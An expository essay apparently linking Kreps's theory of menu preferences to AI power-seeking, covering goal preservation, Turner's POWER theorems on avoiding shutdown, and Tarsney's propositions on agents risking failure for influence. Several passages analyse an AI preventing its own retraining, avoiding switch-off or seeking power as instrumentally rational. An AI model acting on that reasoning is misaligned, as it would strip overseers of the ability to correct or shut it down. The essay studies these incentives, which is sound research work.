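If an agent's options have independent values spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of n options is worth n/(n + 1) on average. Suppose the only drawback of having more options is that the agent must examine each one, which reduces the total value by 0.05 per option. A menu with one option is then worth 0.45, a menu with three 0.60, and a menu with ten about 0.41. If the agent could ignore seven of the ten options without effort, it could get 0.60 from the long menu too. The effort of examining options therefore makes a shorter menu better only if the extra options are hard to ignore, or if whoever shortened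 the menu removed the worse ones.

This matters for AI because planning takes computation. An AI system with a preference for flexibility might still decline options that are probably not worth the computation needed to evaluate them. Declining them would not make it less protective of the few options it cared about.

### Keeping some options and dropping others

People often expect to learn something real about their needs and also expect to be tempted. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, study this combination in someone who has to divide money between spending now and saving for later. Before the time comes, the person values a plan at

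θU(c) + W(k),

where c is the amount spent now, k is the amount left for later, and θ measures how much present spending matters. The person learns θ only when it is time to spend. By then they are also impatient, and maximise

θU(c) + βW(k),

where β is less than 1. The earlier and later selves agree that θ should count and disagree only about β. If a court could observe θ, the person could sign a contract in advance that fixed the right amount for each value. Because nobody else can see it, the person has to choose a menu that leaves room for real needs without leaving too much room for impatience.

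Suppose a woman has £100 for the weekend, U and W are natural logarithms, and β is 1/2. On Saturday she will learn whether θ is 0.5 (a quiet day) or 1.5 (a busy one), which are equally likely. On Friday she wants to spend £33 if Saturday is quiet and £60 if it is busy, but with no restrictions she will spend £50 or £75 instead. The last column of the table gives the budget that would be just as good for her, judged by her Friday preferences, if she were sure to follow them.

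| What she can do on Saturday | Quiet Saturday | Busy Saturday | Equivalent budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend any amount | £50 | £75 | £94.60 |
| Spend exactly £50 | £50 | £50 | £96.70 |
| Spend any amount up to £60 | £50 | £60 | £97.90 |
| Spend either £41 or £60 | £41 | £60 | £99.50 |

She is better off with no choice than with every option, and best off with a partial restriction. The menu with two amounts is best for her because she can no longer spend £50 on a quiet Saturday, and she would then rather spend £41 than £60.

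When θ can take a continuous range of values, the best menu is often a minimum-savings rule, like the £60 limit on spending. Amador and colleagues prove that such a rule is optimal on its own if and only if

F(θ) + (1 − β)θf(θ)

never falls as θ rises to the point where the limit takes effect. Here F(θ) is the probability that the need is no greater than θ, and f is the corresponding density. Many common distributions meet this condition, and nearly all of them do if temptation is weak. As temptation grows, the best minimum rises.

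It makes sense to restrict only the highest spending because an impatient person with need θ behaves like a patient person with need θ/β. If a need as large as θ/β could really arise, the later self can "make a case" for spending that much. But on a busy Saturday, the woman in the example acts as if θ were 3, twice its largest possible value. Her earlier self knows that spending this much would be excessive, so she loses nothing by ruling it out.

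Ambrus and Egorov's *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”* shows that two of the paper's other results were too strong. Amador and colleagues had concluded that the best plan with two possible needs never has to waste money, and that people with the greatest needs should always end up on the budget line, but "money-burning" can be optimal in both settings. For example, a plan might let the woman spend extra on Saturday only if she also throws some money away, which makes the option less attractive when she doesn't need it.

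The same trade-off arises when one party delegates to another. Amador and colleagues apply their results to voters who cap a government's spending and to minimum-schooling laws. Halac and Yared extend the analysis to governments whose circumstances persist, so what a government privately knows this year also helps predict what it will need next year.

### Would an AI protect its present goals?

Omohundro expects almost all advanced AI systems to protect their utility functions from modification, and Bostrom includes this among the means that serve most final goals. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow also finds a bias towards preserving desires in agents whose desires are random. In these cases, the agent uses its current desires to judge whether to change them. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) illustrates this reasoning with an AI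 that makes paperclips and wonders whether to preserve ecosystems instead. The AI compares the two goals by which would lead to more paperclips, so it keeps the goal it has.

*Computational Goals, Values and Decision-Making* gives the general form of the argument in a discussion of the philosopher Wolfhart Totschnig's work. An agent that cares only about maximising its utility function won't take an action that it predicts would change that function, because it would then stop maximising its current function.

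Protecting a goal is different from preferring fewer options, but either can substitute for the other. Suppose an AI wants to build a dam, and there is a 0.1 chance that its developers will retrain it to want a nature reserve on the same site. By its current goals, the dam is worth 1 and the reserve is worth 0, so leaving both options open has an expected value of 0.9. The AI could raise this to 1 by preventing the retraining or by making the site useless for a reserve. Once it has done one, it gains nothing by doing the other. An AI that can keep its goals secure therefore has no reason of this kind to remove its own options, but one that expects to lose control of its goals may rush to take irreversible actions.

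An agent's present goals sometimes give it reason to change them. As the *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) points out, an agent might change its goals so that it always chooses to honour contracts, because others would then be more willing to make deals with it. An AI that expected blackmail might similarly give itself a strong aversion to paying, and let potential blackmailers know. In both cases the agent commits itself by giving up the option of breaking its word or paying the blackmailer, because having that option would affect how others treat it. The agent still uses its old goals to decide whether to adopt the new ones.

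An agent's behaviour can also change predictably while its goal stays the same. A contributor to the online discussion *Terminal goal vs Intelligence* considers an agent that will make cups until 2025 and paperclips after that. We can describe it as having one unchanging goal, "cups until 2025, thenceforth paperclips", and it would then have no reason to resist the switch.

An AI might instead think that its later values will be more accurate than its present ones. In a story from the same discussion, a crowd can't agree on which alternative is best. One man suggests picking the alternative that leaves them most free to change the decision, since they may find out later which is best. This is good advice if they will change their minds because of evidence, but an AI might also expect to change its mind because of manipulation, faulty training or a persuasive bad argument.

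Suppose the AI with the dam now thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a reserve is the right use of the site. The right use is worth 1 and the wrong use is worth 0. If the AI is sure to learn which is right before it acts, keeping both options open is worth 1 and committing to the dam is worth 0.9. Now suppose the AI will always recognise when a reserve is right, but there is also a chance f that the dam is right and the AI will become convinced that the reserve is. Keeping both options open is then worth 1 − f, so the AI should commit to the dam if f is above 0.1.

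An AI can sometimes work out that this danger exists without knowing where the bad influence will come from. If it thinks there is a 0.1 chance that a reserve is right, but a 0.3 chance that it will become convinced of it, then at least two thirds of the cases where it is convinced must be mistakes, so keeping both options open is worth at most 0.8. Its later beliefs, averaged over what might happen, don't match its present ones, so it can't regard the whole change as learning in Skyrms's sense.

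This puts the AI in much the same position as the woman with £100, who can't arrange in advance to give in to real needs but not to impatience. If the AI could reliably tell evidence from manipulation, it could keep the reserve available and switch to it only when the evidence supported doing so. If it can't, a partial restriction may be best, such as allowing itself to switch only after a delay or an independent review.

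### Is it irrational to let a goal go?

Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. They distinguish means-rationality, adopting suitable means to one's ends, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines means-rationality similarly. The claim that rational agents will protect their goals relies on means-rationality.

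Suppose a robot has the goal of mending a fence on Friday. The goal will lapse on Tuesday unless the robot presses a button on Monday, and the robot doesn't press it. On Friday the fence is still broken, but the robot no longer has the goal, so it isn't neglecting the means to any goal it has. On Monday it still had the goal, but it hadn't yet failed to achieve it. Southan and colleagues conclude that abandoning a goal is not in itself a failure to take a required means to a goal the agent has.

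The natural objection is that the robot acts irrationally on Monday, when it still wants the fence mended and can see that this won't happen unless it presses the button. On this view, it is irrational not to take a means that one knows to be necessary to one's goal, even if the resulting failure comes later. Southan and his coauthors reply that when the missing means is the goal itself, the agent is only setting itself up to fail at something that will no longer be its goal when the failure occurs.

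Some philosophers hold a "wide-scope" view of means-rationality, on which an agent should not intend an end without also intending what it believes to be the necessary means. The agent can comply by adopting the means or by giving up the end, so the robot could drop its goal of mending the fence. But the view doesn't settle which the robot should do, and on Monday the robot still has a goal that counts in favour of pressing the button.

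Whether the reply succeeds depends on the robot's goal. If the robot wants the fence mended, losing the goal is a problem, because the fence will stay broken. If it only wants to mend the fence provided it still wants to on Friday, losing the goal is not a problem. People have desires of both kinds. Someone who hopes to climb a mountain next year may not mind losing interest in climbing, but a parent who wants a child to be safe would be horrified at the thought of no longer caring.

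We can write the two kinds of agent as maximising different sums. Let sₜ be the state of the world at time t, and let Vₜ be the agent's goal at that time, with V₀ as its goal now. Then the agents maximise the expected value of

Σₜ V₀(sₜ) or Σₜ Vₜ(sₜ).

An agent that maximises the sum on the left judges the whole future by its present goal, so it will normally protect that goal. Omohundro and Bostrom have this kind of agent in mind, and the reply to Southan and colleagues is correct for it. An agent that maximises the sum on the right judges each moment by the goal it will have then. Southan and colleagues' argument shows that we can't tell from means-rationality alone which kind of agent an AI will be. It also shows that abandoning a goal can be rational, but not that an AI would do it.

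The agent on the right is like the diner who treats Friday's taste as authoritative. If it can change what it will want, it can satisfy itself without more options by choosing a goal that is easy to achieve. Suppose someone offers the diner a free pill that guarantees she will want steak on Friday. How much the pill is worth to her depends on whether she simply wants to satisfy Friday's taste or thinks it is evidence about which dish is really better.

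| How she regards Friday's taste | Steak only | Both dishes | Steak only, with the pill | Both dishes, with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As a mistake if it differs from today's | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| As something to satisfy | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| As evidence about which dish is better | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If she only wants to satisfy Friday's taste, the pill is as good as adding chicken to the menu, and she would take whichever was cheaper. If she regards that taste as evidence of which dish is better, the pill is useless at the steakhouse and harmful at the restaurant with both dishes, because it would keep her from noticing when chicken is better, which happens one night in ten. So an AI that is unsure of its values and can edit them won't necessarily seek options. It needs to keep options open only if it wants to find out which values are right and can't do so before the menu is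 fixed.

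## How does the result relate to theorems on power-seeking AI?

The best-known theorems about option-seeking AI concern agents that know exactly what they want. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2021) proves that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep a range of options available. It also defines POWER, a measure of how well an agent can achieve its goals from its current state. POWER has the same mathematical form as Kreps's value of a menu, but Kreps's diner, unlike these agents, doesn't yet know what she will want.

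### Futures as items on a menu

A Markov decision process is a standard model of an agent that acts one step at a time. It has a set of states, such as a robot's possible positions, and a set of actions for each state. (These states are situations in the world, unlike Kreps's subjective states, which are possible tastes.) The current state and the action determine either the next state or the probability of each possible next state. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. A reward t steps from now counts γᵗ times as much as the same reward now, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1. A policy is a rule that picks an action for every state.

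In one of Turner and colleagues' examples, an agent can go left, go right, or enter a terminal state that it can never leave. Suppose the agent is a robot, the terminal state is being switched off, and each side has a room with two corners. In the right-hand room, the robot can stay in either corner or move between them. In the left-hand room, it can stay in one corner but must leave the other as soon as it arrives.

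A visit distribution records how often the robot will be in each state under a given policy, with later visits discounted like later rewards. Suppose γ is 1/2 and the robot starts in the near corner of the right-hand room. That first visit counts as 1, the visit at the next step counts as 1/2, the one after that as 1/4, and so on, for a total of 2 across all states.

| Policy | Visits to near corner | Visits to far corner |
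|---|---|---|
| Stay | 2 | 0 |
| Move to the far corner and stay there | 1 | 1 |
| Go back and forth | 4/3 | 2/3 |

A visit distribution contains everything about a possible future that matters for reward. To find a policy's total value, we multiply the visits to each state by the reward there and add up the results. The best the robot can do from state x with reward function r is therefore

V(x, r) = max Σ f(y) r(y),

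where the sum is over all states y, and the maximum is over the visit distributions f that the robot can attain from x. Going back and forth is never the only best policy. Whichever corner has the higher reward, the robot does at least as well by going there and staying.

### Averaging over goals

Someone who can achieve many different goals is powerful in an ordinary sense of the word. Turner and colleagues make this precise by taking the best future the agent could attain under each reward function and averaging over a probability distribution of reward functions. The result is the average optimal value of a state:

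E[V(x, r)] = E[max Σ f(y) r(y)].

This has two flaws as a measure of power. It includes the reward for the state the agent is already in, which the agent can't affect, and it usually grows without limit as γ approaches 1. POWER corrects both:

POWER(x) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V(x, r) − r(x)].

We can also write POWER in terms of how the agent divides its future between states. If we subtract the robot's initial visit from each row of the table, what remains adds up to 1. The robot can spend all of its (discounted) future in the near corner, all of it in the far corner, or 1/3 in the near corner and 2/3 in the far one. For other discount rates, the factor (1 − γ)/γ rescales the remainder so that it still adds up to 1. If d(y) is the share of the future spent in state y, then

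POWER(x) = E[max Σ d(y) r(y)].

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number, uniform between 0 and 1. Once the robot is off, it stays off, so the POWER of that state is the average reward, 1/2. From either corner of the right-hand room, the robot can spend its whole future in whichever corner has the higher reward. The larger of two such rewards is 2/3 on average, so each corner's POWER is 2/3. In the left-hand room, the robot can stay in one corner but can be in the other only every other step, even if the other has the higher reward. The POWER of the corner where it can stay is about 0.61 when γ is 1/2, and falls towards 0.58 as γ approaches 1.

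A step that the agent can undo has little effect on POWER if the agent is patient. Turner and colleagues prove that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. If γ is 0.99, moving between them changes POWER by at most 0.01. Switching off the robot lowers its POWER by 1/6 because it can't switch itself back on.

### Kreps's formula in a different setting

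To compare POWER with the value of a menu, suppose there is a finite list of reward functions, each with probability p(r). The two formulas are then

POWER(x) = Σᵣ p(r) max Σ d(y) r(y)

v(A) = Σₛ max U(z, s).

Let each item z be one way of dividing up the future, and let the menu A contain every division the agent can attain from x. Let each taste s be a reward function r, and let U(z, s) = p(r) Σ d(y) r(y). Then the second formula becomes the first. Average optimal value has the same form, with visit distributions in place of shares of the future. If rewards can take a continuous range of values, as in the uniform example, an average over that range replaces the outer sum.

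POWER therefore satisfies both of Kreps's axioms when we use it to rank sets of futures. Adding a future to a set can't lower its POWER. If a future adds no POWER to a set, it also adds none to any larger set that contains the first.

The match is even closer with Dekel and his coauthors' version of the theory, in which menus contain lotteries and every taste obeys expected utility. The shares of a future are never negative and add up to 1, like the probabilities in a lottery, and a reward function scores them the way expected utility scores a lottery. Going back and forth between the corners is equivalent to a lottery over staying in each of them. Having that option adds nothing to the robot's POWER, for the same reason that the agent in Dekel's version gains nothing from being able to randomise between items.

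However, Turner and colleagues start with a distribution of reward functions and calculate how states rank, whereas Kreps starts with a ranking and derives the tastes. POWER needs only the easy direction of his theorem, in which a list of tastes produces a ranking that satisfies the axioms. The harder direction implies that if an AI system ranked sets of futures in a way that satisfied both axioms, it would act as if it had a list of possible goals and added up the value of the best future for each, even if nobody had programmed it with such a list.

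In their survey of related work, Turner and colleagues compare their results to an economic theory about which paths of accumulation tend to be optimal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) comes closer to Kreps by restating POWER so that the probabilities are the agent's own beliefs about its reward function. On that reading, the agent must also learn its reward function in time to act on it, because otherwise it can't choose the best future for each possible reward function.

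### Uncertainty about an agent and uncertainty within it

The probabilities in Turner and colleagues' theorems usually describe what someone else doesn't know about an agent. For example, developers may know where they will deploy a system but not exactly which reward function it will optimise, even though each possible agent may know its own reward function perfectly. In Kreps's model, a single agent has to allow for all the tastes it might turn out to have. The same probabilities can therefore lead to different behaviour, depending on whether the uncertainty is an observer's or the agent's own.

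Suppose the robot has to choose between switching off and entering the right-hand room, and can't reverse its decision. For simplicity, we ignore the time it spends in the doorway. The rewards for being off and for being in each corner are independent and uniform between 0 and 1.

If the robot knows its rewards, it will switch off only when being off has the highest reward of the three, which happens one time in three. An observer who doesn't know the robot's goal should therefore expect it to enter the room with probability 2/3. But this robot doesn't value flexibility, because if the near corner has the highest reward, it would do just as well in a room with only that corner.

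Now suppose the robot doesn't know its rewards when it chooses, but will learn them just after it enters the room. Being off is worth 1/2 to it on average and the room is worth 2/3, so it will always enter, and it would give up as much as 1/6 to do so. If it will never learn its rewards, it can only pick a corner blindly. The room is then worth 1/2, the same as being off, so the extra 1/6 comes entirely from learning the rewards before picking a corner.

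| When the robot learns its rewards | Value of being off | Value of the room | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before choosing whether to enter | Its reward there | The higher of its two corner rewards | Enters two times in three |
| After entering | 1/2 | 2/3 | Always enters |
| Never | 1/2 | 1/2 | Has no preference |

The 2/3 in the first two rows is how often the robot that knows its rewards enters the room, and how much the room is worth to the robot that learns them inside. These figures match only because the rewards are uniformly distributed. If the rewards were exponentially distributed with the same average, the robot that knows its rewards would still enter two times in three, but the room would be worth 3/4 to the one that learns them inside.

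In some cases, most agents that know their goals would even avoid the state with more POWER. Turner and colleagues note that seeking POWER can be a detour for most reward functions, because POWER depends on both the size of the rewards and how many reward functions favour a state. Suppose a robot has ten equally likely goals. Going left is worth 6 under all of them. Going right leads to two doors, A and B, and the robot can go through only one.

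| Goals | Left | Door A | Door B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight of the ten | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| The ninth | 6 | 18 | 0 |
| The tenth | 6 | 0 | 18 |

If we built ten robots, one with each goal, eight of them would go left. A single robot that was unsure which goal it had, but would find out before it reached the doors, would go right. It would get 5 with probability 0.8 and 18 with probability 0.2, an average of 7.6. If it would never find out, it would go left, because each door is worth only 5.8 on average. An observer who knew the probabilities of the goals couldn't predict which way a robot would go without also knowing whether the robot itself was uncertain about its goal.

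We can't infer the probability of each goal from POWER, just as we can't from a diner's ranking of menus. An unlikely goal with large rewards can contribute as much to the average as a more likely goal with small ones.

### How long to keep options open

In POWER, the reward function stays the same for the agent's whole future, so an agent that will learn its goal needs to keep its options open only until it has learned the goal and acted on it. If the robot were locked into the corner it picked, the right-hand room would still have a POWER of 2/3, because the robot would already have picked the better corner.

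Krishna and Sadowski's extension of Kreps's theory allows the agent to have a new taste in every period. Suppose the robot's rewards change at random at each step and it learns the new ones before it moves. If it can keep moving between the corners, it gets 2/3 per step on average. If it can't leave the first corner it picks, it gets an average of 2/3 on the next step but only 1/2 on every step after that. An AI therefore has a lasting reason to keep its options open if it expects its values to keep changing and wants to act on each new set, but not if it expects to work out its values once and for all.

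The robot may also have to visit a corner to find out how much reward it gives. Suppose rewards are fixed again, and the robot is in the near corner and knows that its reward is b. If moving to the far corner is irreversible, the robot should try it only if b is less than 1/2. If it can move back, it risks only one bad step, so it should try the far corner whenever b is less than

(1 − √(1 − γ))/γ.

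This threshold is about 0.67 when γ is 0.75 and 0.91 when γ is 0.99. A patient agent should explore even when it is already doing well, provided it can return. Being able to go back therefore helps the robot learn what it wants, and is also useful after it has learned.

### What "most goals" means

The values of 1/2 and 2/3 depend on the distribution of rewards. If only being off could be rewarded, the off state would have more POWER than either room. Turner and colleagues therefore wanted a result that didn't depend on picking one distribution. They got it by counting the ways of rearranging rewards between states.

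Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* illustrates the idea with the video game Pac-Man. Suppose a game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man at once, he reaches a cherry, or he reaches an apple. We can assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these outcomes in six ways. Dying is best in two, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. We can turn any goal for which dying is best into two for which surviving is best by swapping the utility of dying with that of the cherry or the apple.

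The argument for the robot's two rooms works in the same way:

1. Take any reward function under which the left-hand room is better than the right-hand room.
2. Match each state on the left with one on the right, and swap the rewards within each pair.
3. The robot can do everything in the right-hand room that it could do in the left-hand one, so after the swap the right-hand room is at least as good as the left-hand room was before.
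4. The left-hand room is now no better than the right-hand room was before, since it allows only some of the same movements. The right-hand room is therefore better after the swap.
5. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one. For every reward function that favours the left-hand room, there is therefore a separate one that favours the right.

In these theorems, "most" means that among all the rearrangements of any reward function, at least as many favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The same argument applies to POWER if we rearrange a distribution over reward functions instead. This distribution can put all its probability on a single reward function, so the argument doesn't require uncertainty about the reward function.

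Turner and colleagues use this method to prove that states with more options tend to have more POWER and that keeping options open tends to be optimal. They also consider agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Being switched off is only one of the conditions such an agent could stay in permanently, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid being switched off if the agent can reach other lasting conditions. In Pac-Man, for example, a player who avoids dying at the start can still reach thousands of final screens instead of just one.

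Each comparison is counted separately. Most distributions give the left-hand room more POWER than the off state, and most give the right-hand room more than the left, but these needn't be the same distributions. The counts also give every rearrangement equal weight, even though some are more likely than others to be the goal of a real system. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that developers usually try to specify a good reward function, but think it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. Tarsney's model explicitly assumes that any assignment of utilities to outcomes is exactly as likely as any rearrangement of it.

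### Comparing menus without a vote

Kreps's monotonicity axiom doesn't need symmetry because it compares a menu only with smaller menus inside it. Suppose someone locks the far corner of the right-hand room. The robot can now attain only some of the futures it could attain before, so it can't do better than before under any reward function. This means we don't have to count reward functions or say how likely each one is.

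But the axiom doesn't determine whether the robot should prefer the room to being off, since neither set of futures contains the other. Suppose a robot is 90 percent sure it wants to be off, and would value the room equally highly in the remaining cases. It should switch off, however many corners the room has. Likewise, Kreps's diner would choose a restaurant that served only steak over one that served only chicken and salad. Kreps assumes that the agent ranks every pair of menus, but his axioms don't determine how it ranks pairs like these.

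We need a further assumption to get from "a larger menu is never worse than the smaller menus inside it" to "a menu with more items is better". We could assume that the agent's uncertainty is symmetric, meaning that swapping any two outcomes would leave its beliefs about its tastes unchanged. All outcomes are then equally good on average, and if the agent will learn its taste before choosing, a menu with more outcomes is worth at least as much as a menu with fewer. Pattanaik and Xu make a similar assumption in their theorem, that all one-item menus offer equal freedom.

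Such an assumption is more reasonable for an observer who knows nothing about a system's goals than for the system itself. A medical AI might be unsure which of two patients to treat first, but sure that it shouldn't poison either. It would have no reason to want a wider choice of poisons unless it might learn something about its values, before acting, that made poisoning right.

### Beyond optimal agents

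In 2022, Turner and Tadepalli extended the counting argument to any "retargetable" decision procedure, meaning one we can redirect from the smaller set of outcomes to the larger one by changing its settings. The procedure needn't maximise anything, and can even pick an outcome at random.

This makes the result more general, but it also makes "power-seeking" mean less. A player that chooses at random among the three endings from Pac-Man would survive two times in three without giving anything up to do so, which isn't option-seeking in the strict sense. By contrast, an uncertain agent that will learn its reward inside the room will give up as much as 1/6 in reward to get in.

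Turner's dissertation, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the POWER results to agents that are only nearly optimal. The larger the gap in POWER between two states, the more error the result allows. For example, suppose poor planning lowers the robot's average reward by up to 0.1 from the best possible. Its POWER in the right-hand room could then fall from 2/3 to about 0.57, which is still above the 1/2 it has when it is off. If the loss could exceed 1/6, the ranking might reverse.

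*The Veto Variable* (2026) reports that in 2022 the company Gladstone AI released POWERplay, a set of tools for measuring power-seeking incentives in reinforcement learning, which trains an AI system by rewarding some of its behaviour. The tools also cover environments with several agents. According to the same paper, formal results now also apply to goals that a system learns, under assumptions about which goals are compatible with its training.

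*Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025) measures the power of people instead and proposes it as a goal for AI. For each goal a person might have, the paper estimates the probability that the person would attain it. It raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and adds up the results. The base-2 logarithm of the total is the person's power in bits. Someone who can attain any one of four goals with certainty has 2 bits of power.

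Heitzig and Potham suggest an exponent of 2, which means squaring the probability of each outcome and adding up the squares before taking the logarithm. A choice between two certain outcomes then gives a sum of 2. A choice between two coin tosses, with four possible outcomes in all, gives four times 1/4, or 1. The measure therefore favours options that people can rely on. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) derives a measure of this form from axioms.

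For a person who always finds the best way to reach a goal, this total also has Kreps's form, with one term for the best available option under each goal. But Heitzig and Potham allow for people who make mistakes. An extra option gives such a person another way to go wrong, so it can lower the total, which violates monotonicity.

All the results about reward functions are limited when we apply them to trained AI. In 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, a blog post about the theorem, saying that the post was correct in its narrow technical claims but "practically irrelevant to alignment". The problem is that a reward function changes a system's behaviour during training, but the resulting system need not be trying to get reward. Counting reward functions may therefore not tell us much about which goals trained systems will have.

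Kreps's theorem doesn't have this problem, because it derives the agent's tastes from its ranking of menus, however the agent was trained. But it can't predict that a trained system will want more options either. An observer would first have to find out whether the system gives anything up for a combined menu, and whether it expects to learn something before it chooses.

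## Does valuing options lead an agent to seek power?

An AI system might value options for the same reason that a diner pays for a longer menu. The diner gains no control over anyone else, but the AI system might still seek power, because power makes more outcomes attainable. Tarsney examines this step from valuing options to seeking power, defining power as the ability to influence how likely different outcomes are.

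An agent at the start of a decision tree can follow many strategies, and each strategy gives it a lottery over final outcomes. The tree is therefore a menu of lotteries, like the menus in Dekel and colleagues' version of Kreps's theory. The agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of lotteries.

### Power as a larger set of lotteries

Suppose a town will build a park, a library or a market on an empty lot, each with a 1/3 chance. An AI planner could gain influence over the decision through either a permit or a publicity budget. The permit would let it guarantee the park. The budget would let it raise the chance of any one project to 1/2, leaving 1/4 for each of the others. The planner wouldn't have to use either.

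Under Tarsney's simplest definition, inclusion, one position gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and at least one more. The permit and the budget both increase power in this sense. A stricter definition, interiority, requires the old lotteries to lie strictly inside the new set, so that the agent can start from any of them and shift a little probability towards any outcome. Only the budget meets this definition, because the permit can't help a planner that wants a library.

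Tarsney then asks what an observer could predict about an agent with a random utility function. The draw must treat all outcomes alike, cover every region of possible utility functions, and have no chance of producing an agent indifferent between all outcomes. The agent knows its own utilities, is certain they won't change, and picks at random when two options tie.

His Proposition 1 is that such an agent is more likely than not to choose a position that is more powerful by inclusion. The proof has four steps:

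1. No utility function favours the smaller set, because every lottery in it is also in the larger one.
2. Take a lottery that only the larger set contains. The agent can randomise between strategies, so the smaller set has no dents or gaps, and a flat surface can separate it from the new lottery.
3. The direction across that surface corresponds to a utility function that ranks the new lottery above everything in the smaller set.
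4. A slightly different utility function would give the same result, so a random agent has some chance of strictly preferring the larger set. If it doesn't, the two sets tie, and it picks the larger one half the time.

For example, suppose the planner's utilities for the three projects are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. Half the time, the park's utility is above the average of the three, and the planner takes the permit. Otherwise the permit is useless to the planner, so it tosses a coin to decide whether to take it. Overall, it takes the permit three times in four.

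According to Proposition 2, a random agent is practically certain to choose a position that is more powerful by interiority. The agent's favourite lottery from the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger set, so the agent can move a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more and get a better lottery that is still available.

### What an agent would risk for power

Proposition 2 goes beyond the obvious point that free abilities are useful. It gives the agent a strict gain, so the agent will give something up or take some risk to get it. Suppose the planner values the park at 1, the library at 1/2 and the market at 0. The default lottery is worth 0.5 to it. With the budget, it can get half of 1 plus a quarter of 1/2, or 0.625. If seeking the budget carried a risk p that the town would simply build the market, the planner would still seek it if (1 − p) × 0.625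 were more than 0.5, meaning the risk was below 20 percent. A planner that most wanted a market would take no risk to get the permit.

This planner knows what it wants, so it is like Alice when she pays to add steak to a menu of fish. It would pay just as much for a budget it could spend only on the park. Now suppose the planner doesn't know its goal, and each way of assigning the values 1, 1/2 and 0 to the three projects is equally likely.

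| What the planner knows about its goal | Value of a budget for any project | Value of a budget for the park only |
|---|---|---|
| Knows that it wants the park most | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| Will learn its goal before spending | 0.125 | 0.042 |
| Will never learn its goal | 0 | 0 |

Only the planner in the second row gives up more for influence over all three projects. If it never learns its goal, each project is worth 1/2 to it on average, so it has no use for influence.

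Having several values can also remove an agent's desire for influence. Suppose one of the planner's values scores the park 1, the library 1/2 and the market 0, while another reverses those scores. If the planner weights the two values equally, every project is worth 1/2, so it would give up nothing for the budget even though it holds two strong values. If the weights are 0.6 and 0.4, the budget is worth 0.025, a fifth of what it was worth when the planner had only the first value.

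A planner with no rule for combining its values might act only when an action is better according to all of them. The budget can meet this test more easily than a single new dish could for Nora, because it allows small shifts in every direction. Unless some weighting of the planner's values makes them cancel out, at least one shift is an improvement according to all of them, so getting the budget is also an improvement if the sacrifice it requires is small enough.

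Tarsney argues that several familiar instrumental goals fit his definitions. With some idealisation, an agent that survives can still get the lottery it would have got by dying, because it can do nothing. Free information never shrinks the set of lotteries available to the agent because, as in Good's theorem, the agent can ignore it. Resources such as money or computing power come closest to interiority because they can help with many different ends, though he considers this the more idealised case.

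In practice, however, gaining one option usually means losing another, so neither definition applies. Tarsney therefore also considers rearranging the outcomes, as Turner and colleagues do, but this gives weaker results. Suppose one office gives the planner a fixed lottery with chances of 1/2 for the park, 1/3 for the library and 1/6 for the market. A second office lets it choose between two lotteries, with chances, in the same order, of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6 or of 1/6, 2/3 and 1/6. Swapping the park and the library turns the first office's lottery into one of the second's, so by this standard the second office offers more choice. But both of its lotteries give the library a higher chance and the park a lower one than the first office does, so the planner goes there only if it prefers the library to the park. A random planner has that preference half the time, so it is no more likely to choose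 the second office than the first.

If a rearranged copy of the smaller set lies strictly inside the larger one, a random agent is more likely than not, though not certain, to choose the larger set.

### Preventing the worst or promoting the best

According to Tarsney's Proposition 5, no measure both ranks every position by power and always predicts which one a random agent would probably choose, because agents with different kinds of goals want different kinds of power.

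Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. In one position, the agent can rule out any one of them, and the other nine are then equally likely. In another, it can give any one outcome a chance of 1/4, leaving each of the others with a chance of 1/12. An "easy to please" agent values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0, while a "hard to please" agent values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0.

| Agent | Can rule out one outcome | Can promote one outcome |
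|---|---|---|
| Easy to please | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to rule out the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants to promote the one good outcome. If an observer knows only that the agent's goals are random in Tarsney's sense, the distribution of goals could put nearly all the probability on either kind of agent. Any ranking of one position above the other would therefore give the wrong prediction for some permissible distribution.

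An agent with uncertain values faces the same problem when it decides what kind of options to collect. Suppose it will learn its values before acting, but doesn't yet know whether it will be easy or hard to please. Given the numbers in the table, it should prefer the power to rule something out if the chance that it will be easy to please is above 5/8. So even if we knew that an AI was uncertain about its values and wanted to keep its options open, we might not know whether it would seek the power to rule things out or to make them happen.

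Tarsney makes an exception for absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome for certain. It gives an agent every option that other positions offer, so no position is better for an expected-utility maximiser, whatever its goal. Nearly absolute power is nearly as good. But agents differ in how much they would risk for absolute power. The hard-to-please agent that can promote one outcome has an expected value of 0.25, so if failure were worth 0, it would accept up to a 75 percent chance of failure. The easy-to-please agent that can rule out one outcome already has an expected value of 1, so it would take no risk.

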